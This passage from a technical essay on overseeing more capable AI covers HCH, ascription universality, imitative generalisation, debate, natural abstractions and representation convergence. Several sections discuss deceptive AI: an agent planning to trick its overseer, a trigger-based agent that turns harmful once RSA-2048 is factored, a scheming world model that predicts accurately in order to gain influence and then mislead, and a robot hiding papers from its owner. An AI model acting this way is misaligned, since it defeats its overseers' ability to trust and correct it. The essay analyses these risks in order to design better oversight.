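For example, the robot could carry a glass across a wet floor now or wait until the floor dries. One world model, with a probability of 80 per cent, predicts that its wheels will grip. The other predicts that it will slip and break the glass. HCH is 70 per cent sure that this is an ordinary glass, whose loss costs 10 points, and 30 per cent sure that it is an heirloom, whose loss costs 100. A safe delivery is worth 5 points now and 3 later. Carrying the glass now has an expected score of

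$$0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times (0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 100) = -3.4$$

so the robot waits. A planner that used only the likelier world model and the likelier utility function would compare 5 with 3 and carry the glass at once.

This design would make the agent's goal easier to inspect, because the search algorithm is hand-written and the goal comes from human deliberation. The utility functions still have to apply to whatever the world models contain, so ontology identification remains a problem.

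### Trusting HCH over anything the agent knows

A policy trained on millions of examples may encode facts that nobody in the HCH tree knows, such as how a particular glass slides on wet tiles. To oversee such a policy, HCH has to know those facts too. *Towards formalizing universality* defines ascription universality, which is meant to capture this requirement. A question-answering system is ascription universal for a class of computations if we would trust its answers over any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to those computations.

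We can find out what HCH believes by asking it. A robot's policy may be unable to answer questions, or may answer falsely, so the essay considers every reasonable way of inferring its beliefs. For example, an observer could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it expects to lose. But the method of inference must not work out the answers itself. If a program answers "yes" to everything, we can't conclude that it knows Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

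The essay then defines what it means for one set of beliefs to dominate another. Let $\mathbb{E}_1$ be the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}_2$ those we ascribe to the agent, and $\mathbb{E}$ our own. The overseer dominates the agent if

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_1,\mathbb{E}_2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of expectations. Suppose we learn that the overseer gives the glass a 10 per cent chance of tipping over, while the agent acts as though the chance were 60 per cent. If the overseer dominates the agent, our own estimate should be 10 per cent, because we think the overseer has already taken account of anything useful the agent knows.

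This definition does not require the overseer to be right more often on every question, which is impossible because even true evidence can mislead. It also deals with lucky guesses. If one program always answers "yes" to an unsolved mathematical question and another always answers "no", one must be right, but we have no reason to trust either over a careful reasoner.

Dominance depends on who is judging. The overseer must know everything the judge knows, so a system could be universal from its engineers' point of view but not from its owner's. The essay treats this as a flaw that a better definition might remove.

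No fixed overseer can dominate every possible computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. In the essay, the overseer's resources therefore grow with those of the computation it oversees, ideally staying within a constant factor $k$ of them. In the practical version, the overseer can also examine the computation directly, for example by sharing the weights and activations of the network it is judging. According to the essay, none of its practical candidates is plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, so universality is a goal that HCH is not known to meet.

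### Rewarding an agent that knows more than its owner

The need for this property is clearest when an overseer rewards an agent. A robot's owner who sees only a bare floor would reward the robot equally for filing the papers and for throwing them away. But if the robot's policy distinguishes the two outcomes, a universal overseer must be able to distinguish them too. Similarly, an agent that writes stories may copy from a book the overseer has never read, but a universal overseer would know about the copying if the agent knew.

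Christiano's argument has three steps. The overseer gives each action $a$ a reward equal to the utility it expects, $r(a) = \mathbb{E}_1[U(a)]$. The agent chooses $a_1$ over $a_2$ only if $r(a_1) > r(a_2)$. And because we trust the overseer's expectations over the agent's and our own, we should also expect $a_1$ to be better:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a_1)-U(a_2)] = r(a_1)-r(a_2) > 0$$

Here our expectation $\mathbb{E}$ takes into account the rewards the overseer gave. If the agent came up with a plan to trick the overseer, then by this argument we shouldn't expect it to work, because the overseer would know whatever made the plan promising.

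The conclusion is about what we expect, and we could be wrong. The definition would be satisfied even if the overseer won our trust with convincing but invalid arguments. Christiano argues in defence that worries about AI safety are themselves expectations that something bad will happen, so removing the reason for them is progress. This defence is fair within limits, but it makes the soundness of the overseer's reasoning a separate problem.

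The argument also assumes that the agent keeps choosing the action with the highest reward after training. An agent might instead learn to behave well until someone factors RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored, and then turn harmful. Since the agent might not know in advance that it will turn harmful, a universal overseer might not know either. Christiano proposes training against such cases by letting an adversary describe a situation without producing it, as in "the agent sees that someone has factored RSA-2048".

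### World models that predict well to gain influence

The candidate world models themselves pose another danger to a planner. Candidates are usually weighted by how well they predict. A complicated candidate could simulate a reasoner with its own goals, and that reasoner might predict accurately only to gain influence over the agent. Once the candidate had enough weight, the reasoner could make a false prediction when doing so would change the agent's actions.

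Suppose an honest model gives a probability of 0.99 to each thing the robot then observes. A scheming model gives 0.995, because the reasoner inside it is clever, but it starts with only a hundredth of the honest model's weight. After 1,000 observations, the scheming model's relative weight has grown by a factor of

$$(0.995/0.99)^{1000} \approx 154$$

and it holds about 61 per cent of the total. If it then predicts that papers in the bin will be easy to recover, the planner will largely believe it.

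Universality suggests two remedies. The first is to have HCH filter out malicious candidates. If a candidate's simulated reasoner knows its own goals, a universal HCH knows them too and can discard the candidate. The second is to have HCH supply a better prior (the weights candidates have before any observations). By universality, this prior should be at least as good as the one the scheming reasoner uses for its own predictions. Honest candidates would then predict as well as the scheming model, which in the example would stay at about 1 per cent.

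Filtering fails if a model will mislead the planner but does not yet represent any plan to do so, like the agent that waits for RSA-2048 to be factored. A better prior leaves fewer opportunities for such models, but finding it could be as hard as the original learning problem. Both remedies also depend on universality, which nobody has established for HCH.

### Using HCH to check HCH

The tree could also become malicious even if everyone in it means well. Christiano considers trees with as many as $10^{100}$ people, which is large enough for ideas to spread within them. For example, an answer might contain an argument so persuasive that everyone who reads it repeats it in their own answer. The arguments that spread best would become the most common, whether or not they were true.

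Christiano's remedy is filtered HCH, which checks each answer before returning it.

1. The people in the tree produce an answer and a transcript of every question and sub-question.
2. The checkers, who can themselves call on filtered HCH, look for the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong.
3. They then judge whether, given this argument, they should reject the transcript.
4. They run the check three times. If the majority rejects the transcript, the system returns a symbol meaning "no answer".

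The tree relies on the answers to its sub-questions, but the checkers treat the whole transcript as suspect. They only have to decide whether there is a problem, so a majority vote can settle it.

Suppose any one computation turns malicious with probability $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and a check needs $k = 100$ times the original budget. A check then fails with probability $k\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three checks fail is

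$$3(10^{-4})^2(1-10^{-4}) + (10^{-4})^3 \approx 3\times 10^{-8}$$

Even if every such failure let a harmful answer through, a harmful answer would be about 33 times less likely than the original one in a million. But this gain depends on each check taking little work. With $k = 1{,}000$, the majority would fail about three times in a million, which is worse than having no filter.

It also depends on the three checks being independent, which is doubtful because they examine the same transcript and use the same people or the same trained model. If just 1 per cent of the failures come from arguments that fool all three checks at once, these failures alone have a probability of $10^{-6}$, which cancels the whole improvement. Some inputs may be far more dangerous than others, and an argument that has already spread through one tree can evidently persuade the kind of person doing the checking.

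One precaution is to show each person only short, simple messages, which are harder to use for manipulation than elaborate ones. But this restriction could exclude knowledge that people can use only when they see a lot at once, such as a musician's sense of whether a whole symphony is coherent. HCH might then no longer be universal from the point of view of someone who has that knowledge.

### Searching for a description that people find plausible

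The 2019 proposal leaves open how HCH would learn from billions of observations that nobody could read. Christiano later suggested a method called "learning the prior", also known as imitative generalisation. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed it with Filan (2021) as an addition to debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. *Notes on Learning the Prior* calls the idea "characteristically ambitious" and adds that many details remained to be worked out.

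The method starts with a set $D$ of examples, each consisting of a situation $x$ and its correct label $y$. The aim is to label a new set $D^*$ that may differ from $D$. A neural network trained on $D$ might learn a shortcut that fails on $D^*$. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a description $z$ that people find plausible and that, when people use it, gives the right labels for $D$. It chooses the $z$ that maximises

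$$\log \mathrm{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x,z)$$

where $\mathrm{Prior}(z)$ is how plausible people find the description before seeing the data, and $P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x,z)$ is the probability that a person who relies on $z$ gives to label $y$.

Suppose all the huskies in the training photos stand on snow, while some in the new photos stand on grass. Two descriptions might score as follows, using natural logarithms and made-up probabilities.

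| Description | Prior | Probability given to each correct label | Score with 100 photos | Score with 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf." | 1 in 100 | 0.95 | −9.7 | −55.9 |
| "The photo shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white." | 1 in 100,000 | 0.96 | −15.6 | −52.3 |

With 100 photos, the sensible description scores higher overall although it fits slightly worse, but with 1,000 the shortcut does. The human prior therefore protects against shortcuts only when they don't fit the data much better than the right explanation does.

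The full algorithm trains models to imitate people, because people can't evaluate every candidate themselves.

1. People judge how plausible sample descriptions are, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People label sample cases using a given description, and a second model learns to predict those labels.
3. A search uses both models to find the best description, $z^*$. People keep supplying new judgements for the kinds of description the search is currently considering.
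4. People read $z^*$ and use it to label a random sample of cases from $D^*$.
5. A final model learns from these labels and fills in the rest of $D^*$.

The final model only has to label more photos from the same collection, because the people who use $z^*$ do the generalising from snow to grass.

Rare failures can still go unnoticed, as in any random sample of tests. Christiano accepts that the method guarantees only good average quality and that such failures need a separate remedy.

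The method could produce a world model in the same way. For the robot, $x$ would be a situation and an action, and $y$ would be what happened next. The description $z$ might include rules such as "a full glass tips over if something knocks the table hard". Someone with $z$ could predict the effects of a new plan and check the prediction by reading the rules behind it. The method also avoids the main weakness of a chain of thought, because the predictions come from people, or imitations of people, who rely on $z$.

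### When nobody can read the whole description

A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano at first imagined that $z$ might be a library of books, or even trillions of words never written out in full, with another model producing any passage on request. Two AI systems could then debate what $z$ implies about a new situation, citing short passages to a human judge who had read almost none of the rest. Christiano thought plain text of this length would be too hard to handle and preferred a hierarchy, in which each part breaks down into slightly simpler parts until a person can read them.

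At that size, $z$ is readable only in the sense that people can look up any part of it. The owner could ask for the passages about glasses but couldn't check that no other passage contradicted them. The size of $z$ also makes the prior hard to judge. One critic pointed out that the plausibility of a huge set of claims can't be calculated piece by piece, because the claims may interact in complicated ways. Barnes replied by suggesting that amplified people need only judge whether a given change makes $z$ more or less plausible. This is easier than rating all of $z$, but they still have to notice when a change conflicts with a passage elsewhere in it.

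Alternatively, $z$ can be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People can then use the network for work that is hard to describe, such as finding edges in an image, and read the notes to understand the rest. The search adjusts the notes and the weights together.

Wrong notes are the main risk, since accurate predictions wouldn't reveal that the search had labelled a snow detector "husky detector". The human prior should help, because a person could see that the "husky detector" switches on without any signal from the parts for ears, tail or fur, and reject the note as implausible. People can do this because they already know what a dog detector should depend on, but they have no such expectations for a part of the network that predicts how proteins fold.

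Christiano later moved away from using one model that outputs a vast text. He came to think that $z$ would have to be about as large as the network it competes with and reflect that network's structure, so finding a description would in effect again require understanding a neural network. Finding $z$ could also be much harder than training an ordinary network, because a search over text can't follow a gradient. Christiano and Barnes suggest narrowing the search by having people propose descriptions and training a model to imitate their proposals.

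### Knowledge that belongs to the training process

An overseer that knows everything the finished agent knows could still miss why the agent acts as it does. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger imagines replacing a system that deceives its programmers with a lookup table of the same outputs. The table does no reasoning, so an observer might find no beliefs to ascribe to it and conclude that it is hiding nothing. Its outputs would still deceive the programmers, because another system did the planning when it filled in the entries.

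Real agents won't be giant tables, but training can produce something similar. A powerful amplified system might distil a plan into simple habits that contain no trace of the plan's purpose. For instance, the robot might have learned to file papers behind the sofa without representing that this hides them from its owner.

In a comment on the essay, Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate and that the overseer should be universal with respect to the process that produced the table. This answers the objection in principle but makes the task much larger, because the overseer would have to understand everything the training process worked out over millions of updates. Hubinger warns that making a finished network transparent might not be enough if its training stays opaque.

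### Evidence on debate and decomposition

Experiments can partly answer whether people can extract knowledge from more capable systems by splitting up questions. Debate works poorly against what researchers call obfuscated arguments, which are so long that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater presents 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the mistake, and a judge who checks ten random steps has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

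*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol designed to reduce the problem. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, gives each a probability, and the prover then picks one whose probability it disputes. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example, it could give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, which makes the chance that all of them are right only about 37 per cent.

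The paper proves that an honest debater can win without needing far more computation than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The 1,000-step argument doesn't seem stable, because raising each estimate from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would raise the overall chance from 37 to 90 per cent. The result therefore helps most when a robust argument supports the right answer, and there may be no such argument for a plan that depends on 1,000 things going right.

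Experiments on easier questions are encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. When weaker language models were the judges, debate raised their accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent. But the debaters could support their answers with quotations from the story, and a debate about a latent vector would have no text to quote.

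*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) directly tests decomposition. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised the summaries until one remained, so people could judge each step without reading the book. Readers who knew the book gave 6 out of 7 to about 5 per cent of the final summaries and 5 out of 7 to about 15 per cent. Summaries written by people averaged roughly 6. Decomposition can therefore work on a text too long to check directly, but most of the summaries fell well short of what a person can write after reading the whole book.

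Hubinger raises a related concern that a tree of people may not be able to reproduce flashes of insight. If solving a problem requires someone to hold all of it in mind, adding more people who each see a part won't help. He notes that only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break problems down, so they could be specially trained.

### Reasoning that works without an explanation

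HCH should do best when a model's reasoning resembles ours. Suppose a model deduces its predictions from a few axioms, such as "wet floors are slippery". HCH can follow the deductions, see that they lead to correct predictions, and conclude that the axioms are probably true. It can then reach every other conclusion the model draws from them.

*Towards formalizing universality* contrasts this with a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. The program fills in a large table of numbers under a few mathematical constraints, chooses the table that maximises a certain quantity, and reads the forecast from one corner. Each row corresponds to some fact about the world, but the program doesn't label the rows with those facts. HCH could easily learn that the forecasts tend to be right, but to gain the program's other knowledge, it would have to work out what each row represents.

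Christiano hopes that HCH could do this by searching for a bridging hypothesis that explains why the table satisfies its constraints and why its forecasts succeed. If row 5 stood for "interest rates rose", that might explain several constraints at once, and a single explanation of many facts is more plausible than a separate one for each. He calls this reasoning speculative. He is more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about agents that design other agents. An agent that designs a new method usually has reasons for trusting it, which HCH could learn, but there may be no such reasons for a method found by trial and error.

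Practice creates a similar difficulty for imitative generalisation. Someone who has spent years handling glasses may judge a safe grip better than someone who has only read the best possible manual. People who rely on $z$ would be like the manual's reader, while a neural network trained directly on the data would be more like the experienced handler. If a robot's advantage came mostly from practice, developers who insisted on a human-readable model would have to accept a less capable robot.

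## Whether human concepts can express what a more capable model knows

People may be unable to put some knowledge into words, such as how to grip an object skillfully. Most methods for making a model comprehensible assume that such cases are rare. If a capable robot predicted events in a kitchen using concepts that people do not have and cannot learn, none of these methods could fully explain its predictions to its owner.

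### Why different learners might find the same concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, which is a reason to expect humans and AIs to share them. Ruthenis's plan for a standalone world model depends on this hypothesis. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts from it that an AI should learn the concepts people already use in domains they understand well, and the concepts they would eventually have found themselves in new ones.

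John Wentworth's main argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that most details of an object have little effect far away from it. A wine glass contains more than $10^{24}$ atoms, and the exact motion of each affects its neighbours. A metre away, random motion in the air obscures almost all of that detail. Only a few facts still matter there, such as where the glass stands, how full it is and whether it is moving. A person and a robot who both have to predict the glass from across the table therefore have reason to represent the same facts. The argument is weaker for a gripper whose sensors touch the glass, because it can use details that don't reach observers across the table.

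Sotala suggested early on that there may be one best way to organise a given type of data for a given task, and that people and AI would both find it. Some of the evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors a network learns for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen", although nobody trained the network to do this. Sotala concedes that a network trained on human sentences may simply be learning human concepts. A commenter gave an example that avoids this problem. The brain's visual cortex and many image networks both start by detecting edges at different angles.

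### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the hypothesis a precise form. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two things they can observe, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out hers, whatever variable Bob uses. The guarantee holds exactly when her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

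$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition, mediation, means that $\Lambda$ explains everything the two observations have in common. The second, redundancy, means that either observation alone reveals $\Lambda$. A variable that meets both is a natural latent.

Suppose two cameras film opposite ends of a room, and the only thing that affects both images is whether the ceiling light is on. Either image reveals whether it is on, and once you know that, nothing else in one image helps you predict the other. Bob's variable must also explain why the two images brighten together, so it has to contain the state of the light. It could contain much more, and Bob might even use the first camera's entire image, which is clumsy but allowed. Alice's variable must be recoverable even from that image alone, which is why redundancy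 is necessary.

The result also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does it again. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer as the first. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knew the coin's bias could name the majority side with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

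Suppose Alice is a robot and Bob is its owner. The owner's concepts are guaranteed to determine the robot's only if the owner makes the same predictions and can explain everything the observations share. A more capable robot predicts things its owner can't, so the guarantee doesn't hold in the case where the owner needs it for oversight.

The result is more useful in the other direction. If images taken at 10:00 and 10:05 each show whether the papers are on the desk, and the robot's latent state explains everything the images have in common, then that state must contain that information, even if the owner couldn't have predicted the images. However, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and a reporter trained on human answers might learn something else. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations.

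### Testing whether separately trained networks agree

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality as they grow. One of their tests used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs were on both lists. An overlap of three gives a score of 0.3. Better language models had higher scores.

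Tests in 2026 have weakened this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks can look more alike without being so. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance similarities can add up. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, measured how high the scores still went, and counted only similarity above that level.

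The correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the vectors. On one of these, CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

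Even this agreement is coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with larger collections of images. A vision network and a language model shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 images, but only 0.08 with 15 million. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still had scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections, so collection size alone can't explain the drop.

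In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so the vision network and the language model both find it. Among millions of images, the vision network finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement was stable at every collection size. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction probably concerns broad categories too.

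Richer captions closed only part of the gap. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, and on one measure of overall structure it stayed at 51 to 58 per cent of the level reached between vision networks. The remaining gap seems to reflect a difference in how the two kinds of network organise details, and not just missing information that a longer caption would supply.

Some of the similarity between networks may also come from their design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models had a CKA similarity of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Network width can inflate CKA, so these figures may be too high, but they are a good reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tries to reconcile the conflicting results by treating each measure as a separate criterion for what two models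 share. On that view, asking whether two models have "the same" representation makes little sense without naming the criterion.

These studies compare networks with each other, not with people, so they are indirect evidence about human concepts. They suggest that a robot will probably distinguish papers from glasses much as its owner does. They give less reason to expect this for finer distinctions, such as that between a boarding pass and a flyer.

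### Where unfamiliar concepts could come from

Networks trained on the same kind of data agree about details much more than networks trained on different kinds. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models ordered descriptions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that a robot with different senses could represent a room differently from its owner. Koepke and colleagues cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, one of warmth for a tick and of echoes for a bat. A robot with a thermal camera might use the warm patches people leave on chairs to predict who will return to the table.

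Different tasks can also produce different concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that nobody would have invented the concept of a pawn without first inventing chess. A robot that loads dishwashers all day might sort dishes by how they drain, and so put a deep plate in the same category as a mug.

Spare capacity is a third source of concepts that people lack. People use the single word "spill" partly because they can't keep track of 500 kinds of spill, but a large network might be able to. According to the essay, new concepts take computing power to develop and use, though this should matter less for more advanced systems. Some advanced concepts save effort, as when a mathematician recognises that a new problem is a case of one already solved.

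According to the essay, a more capable model's concepts may not all be alien to humans. There may be no better way to predict what people will call a dog than to use the features people use. Physicists, by contrast, have replaced their basic concepts several times since ancient Greece. This is an argument and not an experiment, but it seems right to expect more trouble understanding an AI that designs new materials than one that tidies a room.

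### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

An unfamiliar concept is less of an obstacle if people can learn it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that corresponded to concepts, and kept the concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on examples of it, and as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

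Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the concepts without help, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

This is encouraging, but only four players took part. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Some of the gain could also have come from getting used to the puzzles. Because the researchers had already discarded concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

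The grandmasters learned from examples rather than a definition, and choosing the same move as AlphaZero doesn't prove that they used the same concept. This kind of learning could still help with oversight, since an expert who has absorbed a concept may recognise a bad plan without being able to explain why. But the grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and an ordinary user, such as the owner of a cleaning robot, can't study for weeks before approving a plan.

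### Why the smallest model may not be the most readable

A model can also be hard to interpret because it is efficient. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how small a world model can be while still reproducing an environment exactly from an agent's point of view. The aim was to build simulations for testing agents before deployment. Like the brain in a vat in the thought experiment, which can't tell whether its signals come from the world or from a computer, an agent can't distinguish two world models that always give the same probabilities of observations for the same actions.

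In a smaller version of their card-deck example, a robot has four cards, two red and two black. On each turn it sees only the colour of the top card, then either moves that card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. Three different models would reproduce everything the robot can experience.

| What the model tracks | Number of states | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The order of all four cards | 24 | Where each card is |
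| The order of the colours | 6 | Where the red and black cards are |
| What the robot could have worked out so far | 11 | What the robot could know |

The second model merges states of the first that behave identically, which researchers call bisimulation. Swapping the two red cards never changes what the robot sees, so the model needn't distinguish them. The third model has one state for a freshly shuffled deck, two for having seen one card, two for having seen one card of each colour, and six for knowing the whole order of colours. It is larger than the second, but the robot could keep it up to date from its own observations. To track the state of the second model, the robot would need to know the order of colours, which it may not have worked out yet.

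Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the equivalent states of any model that relies only on past observations and actions gives the same smallest model, which in the example has 11 states. Two ideal predictors could represent the deck in completely different ways and still distinguish the same situations. This supports something like the natural abstraction hypothesis, but only for learners with the same actions and observations. An owner who can read the cards might ask where the ace of hearts is, but no decoder could recover the answer from either smaller model because neither contains it.

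Merging identical states doesn't always give the smallest possible model. A state can also be redundant because its predictions equal a combination of other states' predictions, such as state 2's plus state 3's minus state 1's. Removing it leaves a model that must sometimes give state 1 a weight of −1. The weights still add up to 1 and the predictions are still correct, but a probability can't be −1, so nobody could run the model by choosing its states at random or use it to describe what situation the room is in.

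Designers therefore have to trade memory against readability. Testing an agent thousands of times takes less computation with a smaller model, but a larger one may be easier to question. Someone investigating an accident might want a third kind that can run backwards from a bad outcome to find when things went wrong. Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. Their results apply only to exact reproduction, which no learned model achieves, so they describe limits and do not predict what training will produce.

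### What an overseer needs to know

Perhaps the owner doesn't need to understand the whole model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives the example of an AI driving a car, which can ignore planes in the sky but should notice heavy clouds, because rain will reduce visibility. An owner deciding whether to approve a plan could likewise ignore the differences among 500 kinds of spill that wipe up equally well, and would need a new concept only for the kind that stains. This leaves the owner much less to understand, but someone has to check that the description left out nothing relevant.

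Statisticians have a precise condition for this, which Rosas and colleagues also use. Let $X$ be the full latent rollout, $T$ the description made from it, and $Y$ whatever the owner cares about. The description is sufficient if

$$I(X;Y\mid T)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, someone who has read the description would learn nothing more about $Y$ from the latent states.

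An overseer could test whether a description omits information about an outcome $Y$ that is in the model's latent states by training two predictors of $Y$, one that uses only the description and one that also uses the latent states. Suppose 100 rollouts are all described as "the robot clears the papers off the floor", and $Y$ is where the papers end up. They end up on the desk in 80 rollouts and in the bin in 20, so the description leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about $Y$. If the second predictor is always right, the latent states contain all 0.72 missing bits, and adding "to the desk" or "to the bin" to the description would supply them. The overseer can use this test to discover that information is missing before knowing how to describe it.

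The owner also doesn't have to list every relevant concept in advance, because $Y$ could be whether the owner, after seeing the full result, wishes they had stopped the plan. This won't help if the result stays hidden, as with papers under a closed lid, unless an overseer with ascription universality can tell the owner what happened.

As with probes, failing to find missing information is only weak evidence that there is none. The average amount of missing information can also be tiny when the description omits a rare disaster. If one rollout in 10,000 breaks an heirloom and the description never mentions it, the missing information averages only about 0.0015 bits per rollout. The overseer should therefore look separately at the outcomes that would do the most harm.

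A test of whether a robot's latent states add information to a human-readable description can give a perfect score even when both lack what the owner needs to know. Training a robot only to clear floors doesn't require its model to distinguish a boarding pass from a flyer. If the model doesn't distinguish them, its latent states would add nothing to the description, but the owner still wouldn't know which one was going in the bin. To detect this, the overseer has to check how well the full latent states predict what the owner cares about. If they predict it badly, the robot needs a better model before anyone can write a better description.
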